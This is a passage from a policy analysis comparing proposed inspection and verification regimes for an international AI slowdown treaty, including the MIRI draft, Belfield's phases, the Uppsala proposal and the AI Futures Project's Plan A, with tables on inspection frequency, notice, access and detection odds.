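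An appendix describes how monitoring would spread from the largest clusters to the smallest. The times below are based on FP8 at 50 percent of the maximum rate, as in the earlier 28-hour example.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
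| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The appendix doesn't quite match Article V. Owners should have reported all their clusters by day 100, but the authorities may need up to two years to find those with 16 to 100 H100s. Article V makes no exception to its 120-day limit, so a government could miss the deadline while following the appendix. The delay would do little harm in itself, since most chips are in large sites and a cluster of 100 H100s takes almost four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

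On the first day, domestic officials and international personnel would go to the major data centers to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. The appendix doesn't specify how long they would stay.

Large data centers could stay where they are, and their owners would keep the chips. Owners of smaller clusters would generally have to move their chips into bigger facilities and use them remotely. The Technical Body could also tell a country to reduce its number of sites if there were too many to monitor.

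Between updates of the register, a government planning to transfer chips would have to give at least 14 days' notice, get the Technical Body's approval, and let inspectors watch if they chose to. There is no minimum quantity, so the rule seems to apply even when an operator sends a few faulty chips away for repair. Broken chips would count as working ones until the Technical Body had arranged certification of their supervised destruction. These rules would bring inspectors to a site whenever chips moved or were destroyed, rather than at fixed intervals.

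Article V also requires declared facilities to be accessible to inspectors, for example within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. This limits how remote a site can be, not how much warning its operator gets. Inspectors coming from abroad would still arrive too late to catch a fast violation. A 14-hour flight followed by a 12-hour drive would take 26 hours, by which time a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s could be almost finished. A run on 100,000 H100s would have ended before the plane landed.

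### What continuous verification requires

Article VII avoids this problem by keeping the monitoring at the site. Parties accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every declared cluster. The methods may include:

- inspectors on site
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms in the chips, possibly including a remote switch that lets the Executive Council disable them
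- operators' declarations of the work they have run
- recomputation of some of that work

The Technical Body chooses among these methods and can add others, so a site could satisfy the article with cameras and sensors but no resident inspectors, or with inspectors in every server hall.

The draft sets no frequency or notice period for visits to declared sites, and it doesn't require random selection of sites or chips. These omissions matter less than they would with occasional visits, because continuous camera recording needs no schedule. But someone still has to check the cameras for faults and tampering. Baker and colleagues propose checking a random sample of devices, while the MIRI draft leaves these checks to the Technical Body.

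The appendix comes closest to a schedule when it mentions "regular facility inspections" in the last stage of the plan, but it gives no interval. It also suggests spot checks of chip sales records and during interviews, but not of the chips themselves. The draft does not specify how long operators must keep the code and data needed for recomputation.

The Technical Body could also limit what the chips can do, for example by slowing the connections between them to hamper training, as Scher and Thiergart had suggested. Scher and colleagues expect companies that know an agreement is coming to install cameras and network limits in advance, so that inspectors would only have to check the equipment.

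If the Technical Body finds the available methods insufficient, the AI hardware must be off. In-person inspectors, or another method that the body approves, would then continually verify that it stays off. But the rule depends on the body's assessment, and each council member can veto the body's decisions. Read literally, the draft would let the United States or China block a decision to switch off its own chips. Ruling out vetoes on shutdowns would close this gap, though both governments might find that harder to accept.

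### Why the authors want uninterrupted access

Scher and colleagues don't trust remote monitoring through today's chips, because an owner could probably exploit security flaws to get around it or refuse a firmware update that would add it. They conclude that the parties would probably need either to monitor the chips continuously on site or to shut them down until better technology is ready.

The body of the MIRI paper describes a first phase in which inspectors have "ongoing physical access to chips", but Article VII lists inspectors only as one possible verification method. Governments that signed the articles as written would not be promising this access.

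The first phase could require inspectors or other on-site monitoring for roughly three to seven years. Scher and colleagues base this range partly on a 2024 study by Onni Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that ideal security mechanisms for chips would take two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes a capable state that might try to cheat but would face serious consequences if caught. By late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still considered two to five years the best estimate. They thought that fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another one to two years if the parties already knew where the chips were. After this phase, more of the work could happen remotely, with fewer inspections.

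Consolidating the chips at a few known sites is also meant to make it easier for other governments to watch those sites and to disable them if a country broke the agreement. As a reward for joining, the draft lets parties keep and buy AI chips for supervised use, while the coalition tries to deny chips to countries outside it.

Scher and colleagues focus on distinguishing training from inference because this is much easier than checking what an existing model is doing. In August 2025, they judged that existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through inference alone. Models have since become considerably more capable. If a permitted model could do much of the work of AI researchers, inspectors would also have to find out what users were asking it to do. Scher and colleagues expect that controlling inference would require more invasive measures,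 and they warn that monitoring could eventually become impossible.

### Approving training runs in person

Article IV is much more specific about the role of human inspectors. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and, for models that already existed, further training above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits need written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be physically present at the training facility. Either side can refuse or demand changes. Approving these runs is the only routine task that the draft clearly requires people to do on site.

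The government reports each training run to the Technical Body in advance, with all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. The body's staff get supervised access to the data, and the inspectors check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. A new technique would be evidence of forbidden research. The body can approve some small changes in advance, ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the results are worrying.

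The draft also has a rule for number formats, which Miotti's treaty lacked. Inspectors count either the operations performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. An operator therefore can't halve its reported total by switching to 8-bit operations.

The approval procedure would be manageable for small clusters. Sixteen H100s take a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so their owner would need at most about one approval a week. Ten thousand H100s reach the same threshold in 17 minutes. If inspectors needed 26 hours to arrive, as in the example above, the operator would wait about 90 times as long as the run takes.

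The number of approvals would depend on how much training a site does. Suppose a data center with 10,000 H100s uses 100 of them for permitted training and the rest for inference. Those 100 chips could finish a run of 10²² FLOP every 28 hours, so the operator could need about 310 approvals a year. With 1,000 chips it could need about 3,100, or eight to nine a day. Even if each run were ten times as large, 1,000 chips would require almost one approval a day. At such a site, the practical solution would be to keep staff from both countries there almost permanently.

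A country could reduce the demand on inspectors by doing all its permitted training at a few sites. A data center that only ran existing models would never need an approval. Operators could also prepare several runs and have the inspectors sign for all of them in one visit, although researchers often plan the next run based on the last one. The ban on new methods might also leave companies with fewer reasons to train.

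The draft requires inspectors to be present when they approve a run, but not to stay until it ends. Even if they stayed, an order to pause a run of 10²² FLOP on ten thousand H100s would probably come too late.

Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval or oversight, and a large site could finish one in 15 minutes. An operator might try to hide a forbidden run by splitting it into a hundred or more exempt ones, each continuing where the last stopped. The monitoring under Article VII would detect this only if it also covered exempt runs. A visiting inspector who looked only at declared runs would miss it.

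Article IV gives the inspectors no deadline, so a Chinese inspector could delay an American company's training run indefinitely, and an American inspector could do the same in China. Each government would have a reason not to do this, since the other could retaliate. Other countries would not have this protection. A French laboratory would need approval from Washington and Beijing to train a model above 10²² FLOP, but no French inspector would have a say over training in either country.

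The Technical Body can authorize exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe. Under such an exception, it could presume that runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP are acceptable. The text is unclear on whether the operator would still need the two inspectors' signatures.

### Sensitive sites and embedded auditors

Article VII lets the Technical Body vary its methods according to how likely a site is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security rules for inspectors. Scher and colleagues have in mind intelligence agencies and armed forces, which may own more than 16 H100-equivalents for purposes unrelated to AI and may not want any monitoring.

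This exception is hard to reconcile with the reasons for continuous access. The MIRI draft calls for people or equipment on site because remote technology isn't ready, yet the most secretive sites would rely more on technology. If the equipment proved inadequate there, the shutdown rule would require a military to admit inspectors or switch off its chips. Council members are expected to work out arrangements with the owners. The draft also acknowledges that different rules for different sites could weaken the agreement if countries saw them as unfair. Every proposal faces the wider dispute over whether armed forces would accept any inspection.

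The exception also applies only to the methods in Article VII. Article IV has no such exception, so a military that wanted to do a 10²² FLOP training run at a secret site would need a foreign inspector there to approve it, and would probably prefer to train the model somewhere else.

At the other extreme, a large data center that had previously trained frontier models might need more monitoring than usual.

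Article IX would let the coalition check for banned research by placing a different kind of inspector, "embedded auditors" from the United States and China, in selected high-risk organizations. These include former AI research organizations and projects whose work is hard to distinguish from banned research. Inspectors could also interview researchers and keep track of where they work.

The auditors would presumably work among researchers rather than server racks, and the draft doesn't say how many there would be or how long they would stay. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) compared them to the two inspectors at each American nuclear plant. He imagined OpenAI giving up frontier training to work only on products, with auditors checking that it complied. He called the idea a "question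 mark" and was not sure that the methods for checking a research ban would work.

Resident inspectors and auditors would see valuable secrets, and the paper lists leaks of sensitive information among the plan's drawbacks. Article IV bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility. But Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and forbids it to filter the material. A company that handed its training code to the body would have to assume that both governments could read it. Having the code reviewed at the facility, which Article IV permits, would be safer for the company.

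### Challenge inspections

The draft agreement gives figures for challenge inspections that it does not give for declared sites. Under Article X, any party can request an inspection if it has credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Executive Council approves the request by consensus, the host must give access within 24 hours. The limit is 20 such inspections a year in each party's territory, unless the council changes it.

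| Question | Monitoring of declared sites | Approval of training runs | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 16 H100-equivalents at the site | A run above 10²² FLOP | Credible information about a violation |
| Frequency | Continuous; no number of visits | Once for each run | At most 20 a year per party |
| Notice | None specified | None specified | Access within 24 hours |
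| Random selection | None | None | None |
| People on site | Optional | Required when they give approval | Required |
| Who can block it | Either council member can veto the methods | Either inspector can block the run | Either council member can block the inspection |

A veto has opposite effects in the last two columns. If the American or Chinese inspector refuses to approve a training run, the run can't start, so disagreement leads to caution. If either government refuses to approve a challenge inspection, inspectors can't enter the suspected site. The United States and China, the two countries with the most capacity to break the agreement, could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, while ordinary members could not.

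During the 24 hours before access, officials from another party may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles as they leave. This would make it hard to remove thousands of chips, but a day's notice would still give the operator time to delete files. The draft also sets no time limit for the council's deliberations. Under the separate procedure for disputes, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, which is long enough for ten thousand H100s to finish four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

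The inspected country and the country requesting the inspection both have to approve the inspectors. The Technical Body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent arguments over whom to send after a request.

These inspections would be most useful for finding undeclared clusters. They could hardly replace routine monitoring, because 20 a year would cover only a small share of a country's data centers if it had hundreds. If the council refused a request, the other government would have to rely on its intelligence services, which the draft encourages both powers to use. As a last resort, the draft permits a party with credible evidence of work toward superintelligence to take cyber or military action.

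### The version with an international agency

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is a closely related text that appeared online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Many of the articles are almost the same, with the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, 90-day updates and 14 days' notice of transfers. The main difference is that an International Superintelligence Agency would carry out the inspections.

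The agency's 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten countries elected by region. A challenge inspection would need a majority of eight votes, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections a year are the same as in the November draft, but a majority could change the limit.

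Permitted training would need fewer people on site, since American and Chinese inspectors wouldn't have to be present. An operator's government would report a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and give the agency supervised access to the data. If the agency didn't respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead, so an operator might wait a month to do 17 minutes of training. The agency could extend the 30-day period as often as it wanted, subject to appeal.

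The agency would also share information about a declared run with the parties only if it found a violation, whereas the November draft gives both powers all of it. *Article VII*, the page on chip use on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, adds in a footnote that monitoring methods should be secure and, where possible, narrow, so that inspectors don't see military secrets or users' data. The November draft has the same note. The book's version allows different treatment of sensitive sites but doesn't explicitly promise less physical access to them.

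Scher's August talk described a still earlier version, also with an international agency, that set the limit at eight H100-equivalents. By November, Scher and colleagues had doubled the limit to 16 and moved control from an agency to the two leading AI powers. They argue that the United States and China will each insist on verification based on their own analysis, and that the Technical Body should do only the work that has to be centralized. The change makes those two governments more likely to accept the plan. However, the agency would be fairer to other countries, and its majority vote would make challenge inspections a more credible threat.

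### The 2026 versions and the main objections

Scher and colleagues presented the paper at a conference on safe and ethical AI in 2026 with only small changes to the main text. That version keeps the same thresholds and still gives inspectors ongoing physical access to chips at first. The *Summary* of May 2026 also keeps the requirement that American and Chinese inspectors approve runs on site.

According to MIRI's *Summary*, operators would have to shut down a "facility" whose chips inspectors can't verify, while Article VII of the draft requires only the AI hardware to be off. The difference would matter to a company that kept ordinary servers in the same building. Since the *Summary* is informal and heavily abbreviated, "facility" is more likely loose wording than a stricter rule.

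One objection is that the plan wouldn't find all the chips. In his talk, Scher was confident about finding large data centers but unsure about small ones. He also worried that both governments might hold back some chips for secret projects once they learned that inspectors were coming, especially with a year's warning. The paper proposes combining sales records, power monitoring, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections to address this. None of these is fully reliable against a state that wants to hide a small cluster, and inspectors at declared sites can't find chips hidden elsewhere.

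Another objection is that the plan leaves too many chips in existence. If a government expelled the inspectors, it could start a large training run at once. Continuous monitoring would alert other countries, but they might have only hours or days to respond. Scher and colleagues concede that decommissioning the chips and the factories that supply them could extend this period to a decade or more. They prefer to preserve the benefits of existing AI and are optimistic that good verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. Their commentary mentions a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China could each permanently switch off the other's clusters, but they left it out of the draft.

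Critics may also fear that governments would use central data centers and close monitoring to control their own citizens. The paper accepts this risk as smaller than the danger of a few people controlling superintelligence. It suggests narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. The November draft is weak on shared control, since only two governments would sit on the council at first.

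MIRI argues that the agreement could work even if some countries did not join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could detect and deter work outside it. This depends on the members' own chips staying under control. If chips could leave declared sites unnoticed, countries outside the coalition could obtain them despite the export ban.

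## Proposals that limit visits to the largest sites or use them as a backstop

The MIRI draft would put every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents under continuous monitoring. Inspectors would do much less under other proposals, visiting only the largest clusters, responding to suspicious remote data, or confirming that chips stayed off until better equipment was ready. These plans would be cheaper and expose fewer secrets, but most of them rely on remote monitoring to show where a visit is needed.

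### Trial inspections as a last step

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in 2024 and posted online in July 2025, University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield puts inspections at the end of a long sequence. Governments would first regulate their own companies. An International AI Agency would then align national rules and monitor compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny the best chips to countries that didn't comply. The fourth institution he proposes is a US-led project that would train frontier models.

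Under the national rules, companies would report large data centers and training runs, and auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest sites. An auditor could check usage by sending a cryptographic challenge, a short test message, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use. Later, regulators might visit to look for tampering and compare what they found with the usage reports.

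The international agency would grow in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test the newest models. Belfield expected them to do this during 2025.
2. The institutes set up ways to share information and test models together.
3. Governments use international AI summits to agree on common standards.
4. The agency starts to monitor compliance. It compares what companies publish with the rules and with independent findings, and tries out remote cryptographic monitoring.
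5. The agency tries out audits and inspections of frontier data centers.

Each phase prepares for the next. The tests would give governments evidence of how dangerous the models are, the standards would define what counts as a violation, and remote monitoring would give inspectors something to check. Belfield bases the phases on the IAEA, whose first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

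Belfield also delays inspections because they are politically difficult. In the early 1970s, the superpowers got around Soviet objections to inspectors by relying on satellites, aerial photographs, seismographs and spies to verify their arms control agreements. Companies can resist too. In the 1990s, American drug makers lobbied against adding a verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. He would therefore inspect only the largest clusters. Inspectors could be limited to picking chips or racks at random and checking their remote monitoring features for tampering. They wouldn't need access to a company's code.

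Inspectors' workload depends on whether they sample individual chips or whole racks. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips in racks of 32, and the operator has altered 1,000 of them. If the altered chips are scattered one to a rack, inspectors who check every chip in eight random racks have about a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the altered chips fill 32 racks, inspectors need to sample about 280 racks for the same chance. An operator who knew the method would keep the altered chips together, so inspectors should plan for the larger number. They could then check one chip per rack, or about 300 chips in all, as in Shavit's sampling.

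Belfield doesn't say how large a cluster must be to count as one of the largest. He assumes that training a frontier model takes months and a large fraction of a company's computing power, which would leave few sites to inspect. The regulations he builds on use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 percent of their maximum rate, 100,000 H100s would reach it in 29 days and 10,000 would take about 290. OpenAI could do a run of that size in 17 days with a tenth of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates it had at the end of 2025. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors who visited only the largest sites would miss many places where a company could break the rule. Belfield expects thresholds to rise, and he says his proposals would make less sense if distributed training or better algorithms reduced the need for huge clusters.

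The Secure Chips Agreement would add random audits of a chip registry, with physical checks at suppliers from factories to data centers. Belfield thinks random checks would probably be enough because a frontier data center needs so many chips that a large diversion would leave evidence. The audits would show whether chips were missing, but not how the remaining chips were being used.

The challenges to random chips have a similar limit. They work well if a chip is supposed to be idle, but in a busy data center, a chip answering customers' questions and a chip training a forbidden model would both respond late. The auditor would have to compare the results with the declared work. An operator could declare inference while training a model, and an inspector who then checked the monitoring feature would find it working properly.

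Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of US allies, without China. Its inspections could build experience and trust among friendly governments, but they wouldn't verify an agreement between the US and China, the two countries with the most AI computing.

### The Uppsala proposal

Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew up their design at a two-day research sprint that Sweden's Alva Myrdal Centre held at Uppsala in April 2026. About 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students took part. The team analyzed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and published its conclusions in June.

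Inspectors come from three sources in the data. The parties can inspect each other, as under the INF Treaty. They can also create an inspectorate, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, or use an existing one, as under the NPT, which uses the IAEA's. Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors for 95 percent of their mechanisms and institutional inspectors for 4.9 percent. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors for 47.4 percent. The authors explain that two governments can manage mutual inspections, but hundreds of such inspections are hard to coordinate. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

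Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did. The IAEA, for example, uses cameras and seals, and the test-ban treaty's organization has a worldwide monitoring system with 337 facilities. Promises not to interfere with other countries' satellites and similar means of surveillance appeared only in bilateral treaties. There were ten such promises and seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty should also protect this kind of surveillance, which would be new.

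Based on these findings, they propose a new international organization with a Global AI Monitoring Network. The network would collect data on power grids, chip exports, and customers' use of AI through cloud services, along with information that operators volunteer. On-site inspections would form a second layer. Inspectors would visit when the data showed an anomaly or a state requested it, and would also make routine visits to "top-tier" facilities.

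A third layer would trigger some challenge inspections automatically when computing data crossed an agreed threshold, so no government would have to accuse another. This is a sensible way to address states' reluctance to challenge a country with a powerful ally, but the authors leave the choice of threshold for later, along with staffing and the rules on access.

| Choice | Belfield's trial inspections | The Uppsala proposal |
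|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Open | Open for routine visits; otherwise depends on anomalies and requests |
| Notice | Open | Open |
| Random selection | Chips or racks; only the largest clusters | Open; routine visits only to top-tier facilities |
| Length of stay | Open; remote monitoring between visits | Open; remote monitoring between visits |
| Access | Could be limited to checking for tampering | Left for later work |

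The historical data support this design less strongly than the percentages suggest. If each of the 99 mechanisms is either bilateral or multilateral, the published percentages fit only one split, in which 3 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones have institutional inspectors. The comparison of remote monitoring would then be based on only 21 institutional mechanisms, and a few different entries could change the ratio considerably. The entries also aren't independent, because there are three per treaty on average and negotiators often reuse the provisions of earlier agreements.

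Slightly fewer than half of the multilateral mechanisms used institutional inspectors, so the precedent for a new agency is mixed. If the first AI agreement were between only the United States and China, the same data would support having the two governments inspect each other, as they would under the MIRI draft.

Counting treaty provisions also can't show which ones worked. A common provision may have been the easiest to negotiate. Remote monitoring suited nuclear agencies partly because explosions shake the ground and broken seals stay broken, but neither fact is much evidence about whether power data can reveal a training run. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They note that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while older inspections often only had to establish whether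 something was present. The chemical weapons protocols of 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, and inspection protocols would have to change with them.

### When the remote data look normal

The network would be best at finding large undeclared facilities, such as a new building that drew a hundred megawatts. It would be much worse at detecting a forbidden training run inside a declared data center. An operator with 100,000 H100s could break the MIRI draft's limit in a month by moving 1,000 of them from inference to training. Power-grid data would probably show nothing unusual, because those chips would already have been drawing most of that power for inference.

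The other sources also have gaps. Export records show where chips went, but not how their owners use them, and they don't cover chips that a country makes for itself. Data on cloud customers would miss training that a company does internally. An operator that meant to cheat could leave incriminating details out of the information it volunteered.

If inspectors come only after an alarm, they can't catch a larger share of breaches than the alarms do. Routine visits raise that ceiling. Suppose that alarms identify a share *a* of breaches, that every alarm leads to a visit that finds the evidence, and that routine visits independently catch a share *q*. The overall chance of detection is then

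1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*).

The table uses the earlier figures for randomly timed visits to a site whose records last 90 days.

| Breaches that raise an alarm | No routine visits | One routine visit a year | One routine visit a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 61% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

Monthly visits provide nearly all the protection when alarms are poor but add little when alarms are good, in which case it would make sense to use routine visits only as a backstop. Nobody has yet shown which row of the table is realistic for AI. The table may also be too optimistic, because an operator skilled enough to avoid an alarm might also be able to falsify records. If evidence lasted only 28 hours, monthly visits would raise the total in the first row from 10 to just 13 percent.

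The organization could make its alarms more sensitive, but it would then send inspectors to more innocent sites. Suppose it checked each of the 1,360 large data centers that Synergy Research Group counted at the end of 2025 once a week. If 1 percent of the checks gave a false alarm, inspectors would make about 710 unnecessary visits a year. At 5 percent they would make about 3,500, which is more than the IAEA's yearly total. Companies regularly change their software and take on new customers, so unusual readings would be common at honest sites. An operator could also deliberately set off alarms with harmless activity until inspectors stopped taking them seriously.

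The test ban under negotiation in 1963 was better suited to backstop inspections than an AI agreement is. Daley explains that seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, which is why the number of inspections mattered so much. But the seismographs still recorded a tremor at a particular place and time, so inspectors would have known where to go. A training run disguised as inference might leave no such signal.

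Routine visits are therefore the Uppsala proposal's main protection against misuse of declared chips, but they are its least detailed part. The proposal would be considerably stronger if it set a minimum number of visits to top-tier sites and required records to be kept from one visit to the next. Smaller declared sites would still rely on the alarms.

### Plan A

The best-known slowdown plan of 2026 comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. Its *AI 2040*, published on July 9, describes a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. The group presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Semafor's *View*, the plan would pause development for a couple of years. After that, companies in several countries would develop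 more capable AI slowly and in the open.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a writer who contributed some of the plan's text, describes a joint regulatory regime that depends on China. A companion post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, describes rules that would require factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centers that host them to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. To pass inspection, a data center would have to be very secure against cyberattacks, so inspectors would need to examine its computer security as well as its hardware. A supplement by AI Futures Project, *Verification Plan*, describes how the deal would be enforced.

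Inspecting factories and buyers as well as data centers would help reveal missing chips, as would Shavit's directory of chip owners. Such inspections would not help reveal what registered chips were computing.

Plan A addresses that problem partly through transparency. AI research would be public, and data centers that train AI would have to disclose basic information about their work. If companies no longer had research secrets to protect, they would have less reason to keep inspectors away from training code. Customers' data and military work would remain sensitive. Someone would also still have to check that operators hadn't left any runs out of their disclosures.

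The chips would eventually have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Scher and colleagues had considered a similar power for the MIRI draft but left it out. With inspections as a backstop, a government that saw something suspicious could use this power to halt the chips immediately and send inspectors afterward, instead of waiting a day or more for a team to arrive while the training run continued.

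The halt function would be useless if nobody noticed anything wrong, or if the forbidden run used unregistered chips that lacked the software. It would also give each government a way to damage the other's economy over a false alarm or an unrelated dispute, though fear of retaliation might prevent that. The AI Futures Project's scenario also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from nuclear deterrence. Until the software was in place and both sides trusted it, the agreement would need other ways to respond quickly.

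*five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong post, argues that a regulatory body cut off from the outside world would probably lack the expertise for the detailed technical decisions that a slowdown requires. Its author prefers many independent auditors and rival companies with deep access to each other's systems, and thinks this arrangement might be worth giving up several years of slowdown. These auditors would mostly test models and safety measures, so they would complement inspectors who count chips.

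A day after Plan A was published, Larsen (2026) wrote in a follow-up post, *Plan A*, that the group behind the plan still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategies, and called for more research on whether the plan was feasible and desirable.

### Switching chips off first

A pause could also start before monitoring equipment was ready. David (in Somerville) (2026) suggests in the LessWrong post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers and checking on them with inspectors and satellites. Better verification tools would later let the data centers restart. He says he isn't an expert and used AI heavily for the post, but the idea resembles the MIRI draft's rule that chips must be off if inspectors can't verify their use.

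Inspectors would first visit each site, count the chips and confirm that the operator had switched them off. Seals, cameras and power readings would then show whether the chips stayed off. Once engineers had installed equipment that both sides trusted, the operator could restart the chips for permitted work, perhaps one site at a time.

Remote monitoring works much better during the second step than at an operating data center. A thousand H100s drawing 1.3 megawatts are hard to notice at a site that uses 130 megawatts, but they would stand out in a building that should use almost nothing. Backup generators could hide the load from the power grid, though they would give off heat and need fuel. An alarm would also be easier to interpret, because any AI chip running during a full shutdown is a violation, whatever it is computing. The advantage would disappear if the site also held ordinary servers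 that stayed on.

Theft is harder to detect remotely. Removing a chip that is already unplugged doesn't change the power data, so inspectors would have to rely on seals, cameras at the gates and repeated counts. If thieves again needed two months to install ten thousand H100s elsewhere, a count every two months would usually reveal the theft before they could finish a forbidden run. For 1,360 sites, this would take 8,160 visits a year, 2.8 times as many inspections as the IAEA carries out. Live cameras at the gates could reduce that number.

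Inspectors' role would be temporary only if the equipment became available. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes it as still at the pilot and testbed stage in 2026, and Amodo is one of the companies developing it. Hospitals, businesses and governments that used AI would press for an early restart. If negotiators gave in before the equipment worked, the data centers would restart with only visits and unreliable alarms to check them. An agreement could reduce this risk by stating in advance which tests the equipment had to pass.

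AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* instead proposes Whole-Lab Inspection, which could begin without waiting for new equipment. Inspectors would receive digital information and could work alongside employees in laboratories and data centers, where they could question staff and examine hardware by hand. The article compares this with the supervision of banks and nuclear power plants and argues that it would make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide.

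That may be too confident about a government determined to cheat, which could assign loyal staff to a secret project and run it in a part of the data center that inspectors rarely saw. But inspectors on site could ask staff why a group of chips had switched to a different workload, even when its power use had not changed, and compare the answer with what other employees told them. This would require a much larger inspectorate and far more access than Belfield or most companies would accept.

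## How far inspectors may see into a site

The table compares the main proposals on routine inspection of declared sites. Challenge inspections have separate rules.

| Proposal | Frequency | Notice | Random selection | Length of stay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit (2023) | No schedule; number of chips sampled depends on the compute limit | Not specified | Chips, by serial number | Not specified; no resident inspectors | Serial numbers, hashes and signs of tampering; models and data stay hidden |
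| Baker (2023) | Not specified | Often short; hours not specified | Visit dates and chips | Not specified; permanent monitors only at factories | Server rooms, other rooms and sampled chips; rules on data not specified |
| Miotti (2023) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Hardware; rules on software, data and logs not specified |
| Wasil and colleagues (2024) | "Periodic"; interval not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Inspectors always present at certain facilities; otherwise not specified | Chips, logs and training records; limits not specified |
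| Scher and Thiergart (2024) | Not specified | Not specified | Chips | Visits; possibly resident inspectors if they read code | From chip identifiers to code, depending on the equipment |
| Belfield (2025) | Not specified | Not specified | Chips or racks | Not specified | Signs of tampering; no code |
| Baker and colleagues (2025) | Left to the parties | Not specified | Chips or monitoring devices | Visits, with equipment in between | Tampering checks; confidential tests of models, code and data |
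| Harack and colleagues (2025) | Initial inspection, then continuous monitoring | Not specified | Not specified | Long first inspection; resident inspectors not required | All hardware; encrypted code and data go to a neutral data center |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | Continuous monitoring; in-person approval of each run above 10²² FLOP | Not specified | Not specified | Inspectors optional except when approving runs | Chip use, plus code and data for those runs; possibly less at sensitive sites |
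| Andersson Sundén and colleagues (2026) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

None of these proposals specifies how many hours' notice an operator would get before a routine visit. Negotiators could add a number, but the disagreement over what inspectors may see is harder to settle. Shavit and Belfield would keep inspectors away from code and data and rely on activity reports from the chips. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check the training code of larger runs in person. AI Frontiers' Whole-Lab Inspection would give inspectors even wider access.

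Much of the difference depends on whether inspectors trust the equipment. An inspector who trusts a chip's log only has to confirm that nobody has tampered with it, while one who doesn't may have to read the code. The proposals also differ on who gets the information. Harack and colleagues propose processing code and data at a neutral site where neither side could see the other's material, but under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would pass everything it receives to the United States and China.

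### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, and the obvious explanation is that they fear cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a government could remove this fear by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but that it usually refuses because they would also see things that could help an enemy, such as a poorly defended base. A workable agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

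Their model expresses the first requirement as an inequality. Suppose that a secret effort to arm costs *k*, succeeds with probability *λ* in a given period, and would then leave the cheater better off by *G* than if it had been caught and punished. If the effort hasn't yet succeeded, monitoring detects it with probability *τ*. Let *S* be what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is also the most that the monitoring side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future gains, an agreement can deter cheating if

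[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

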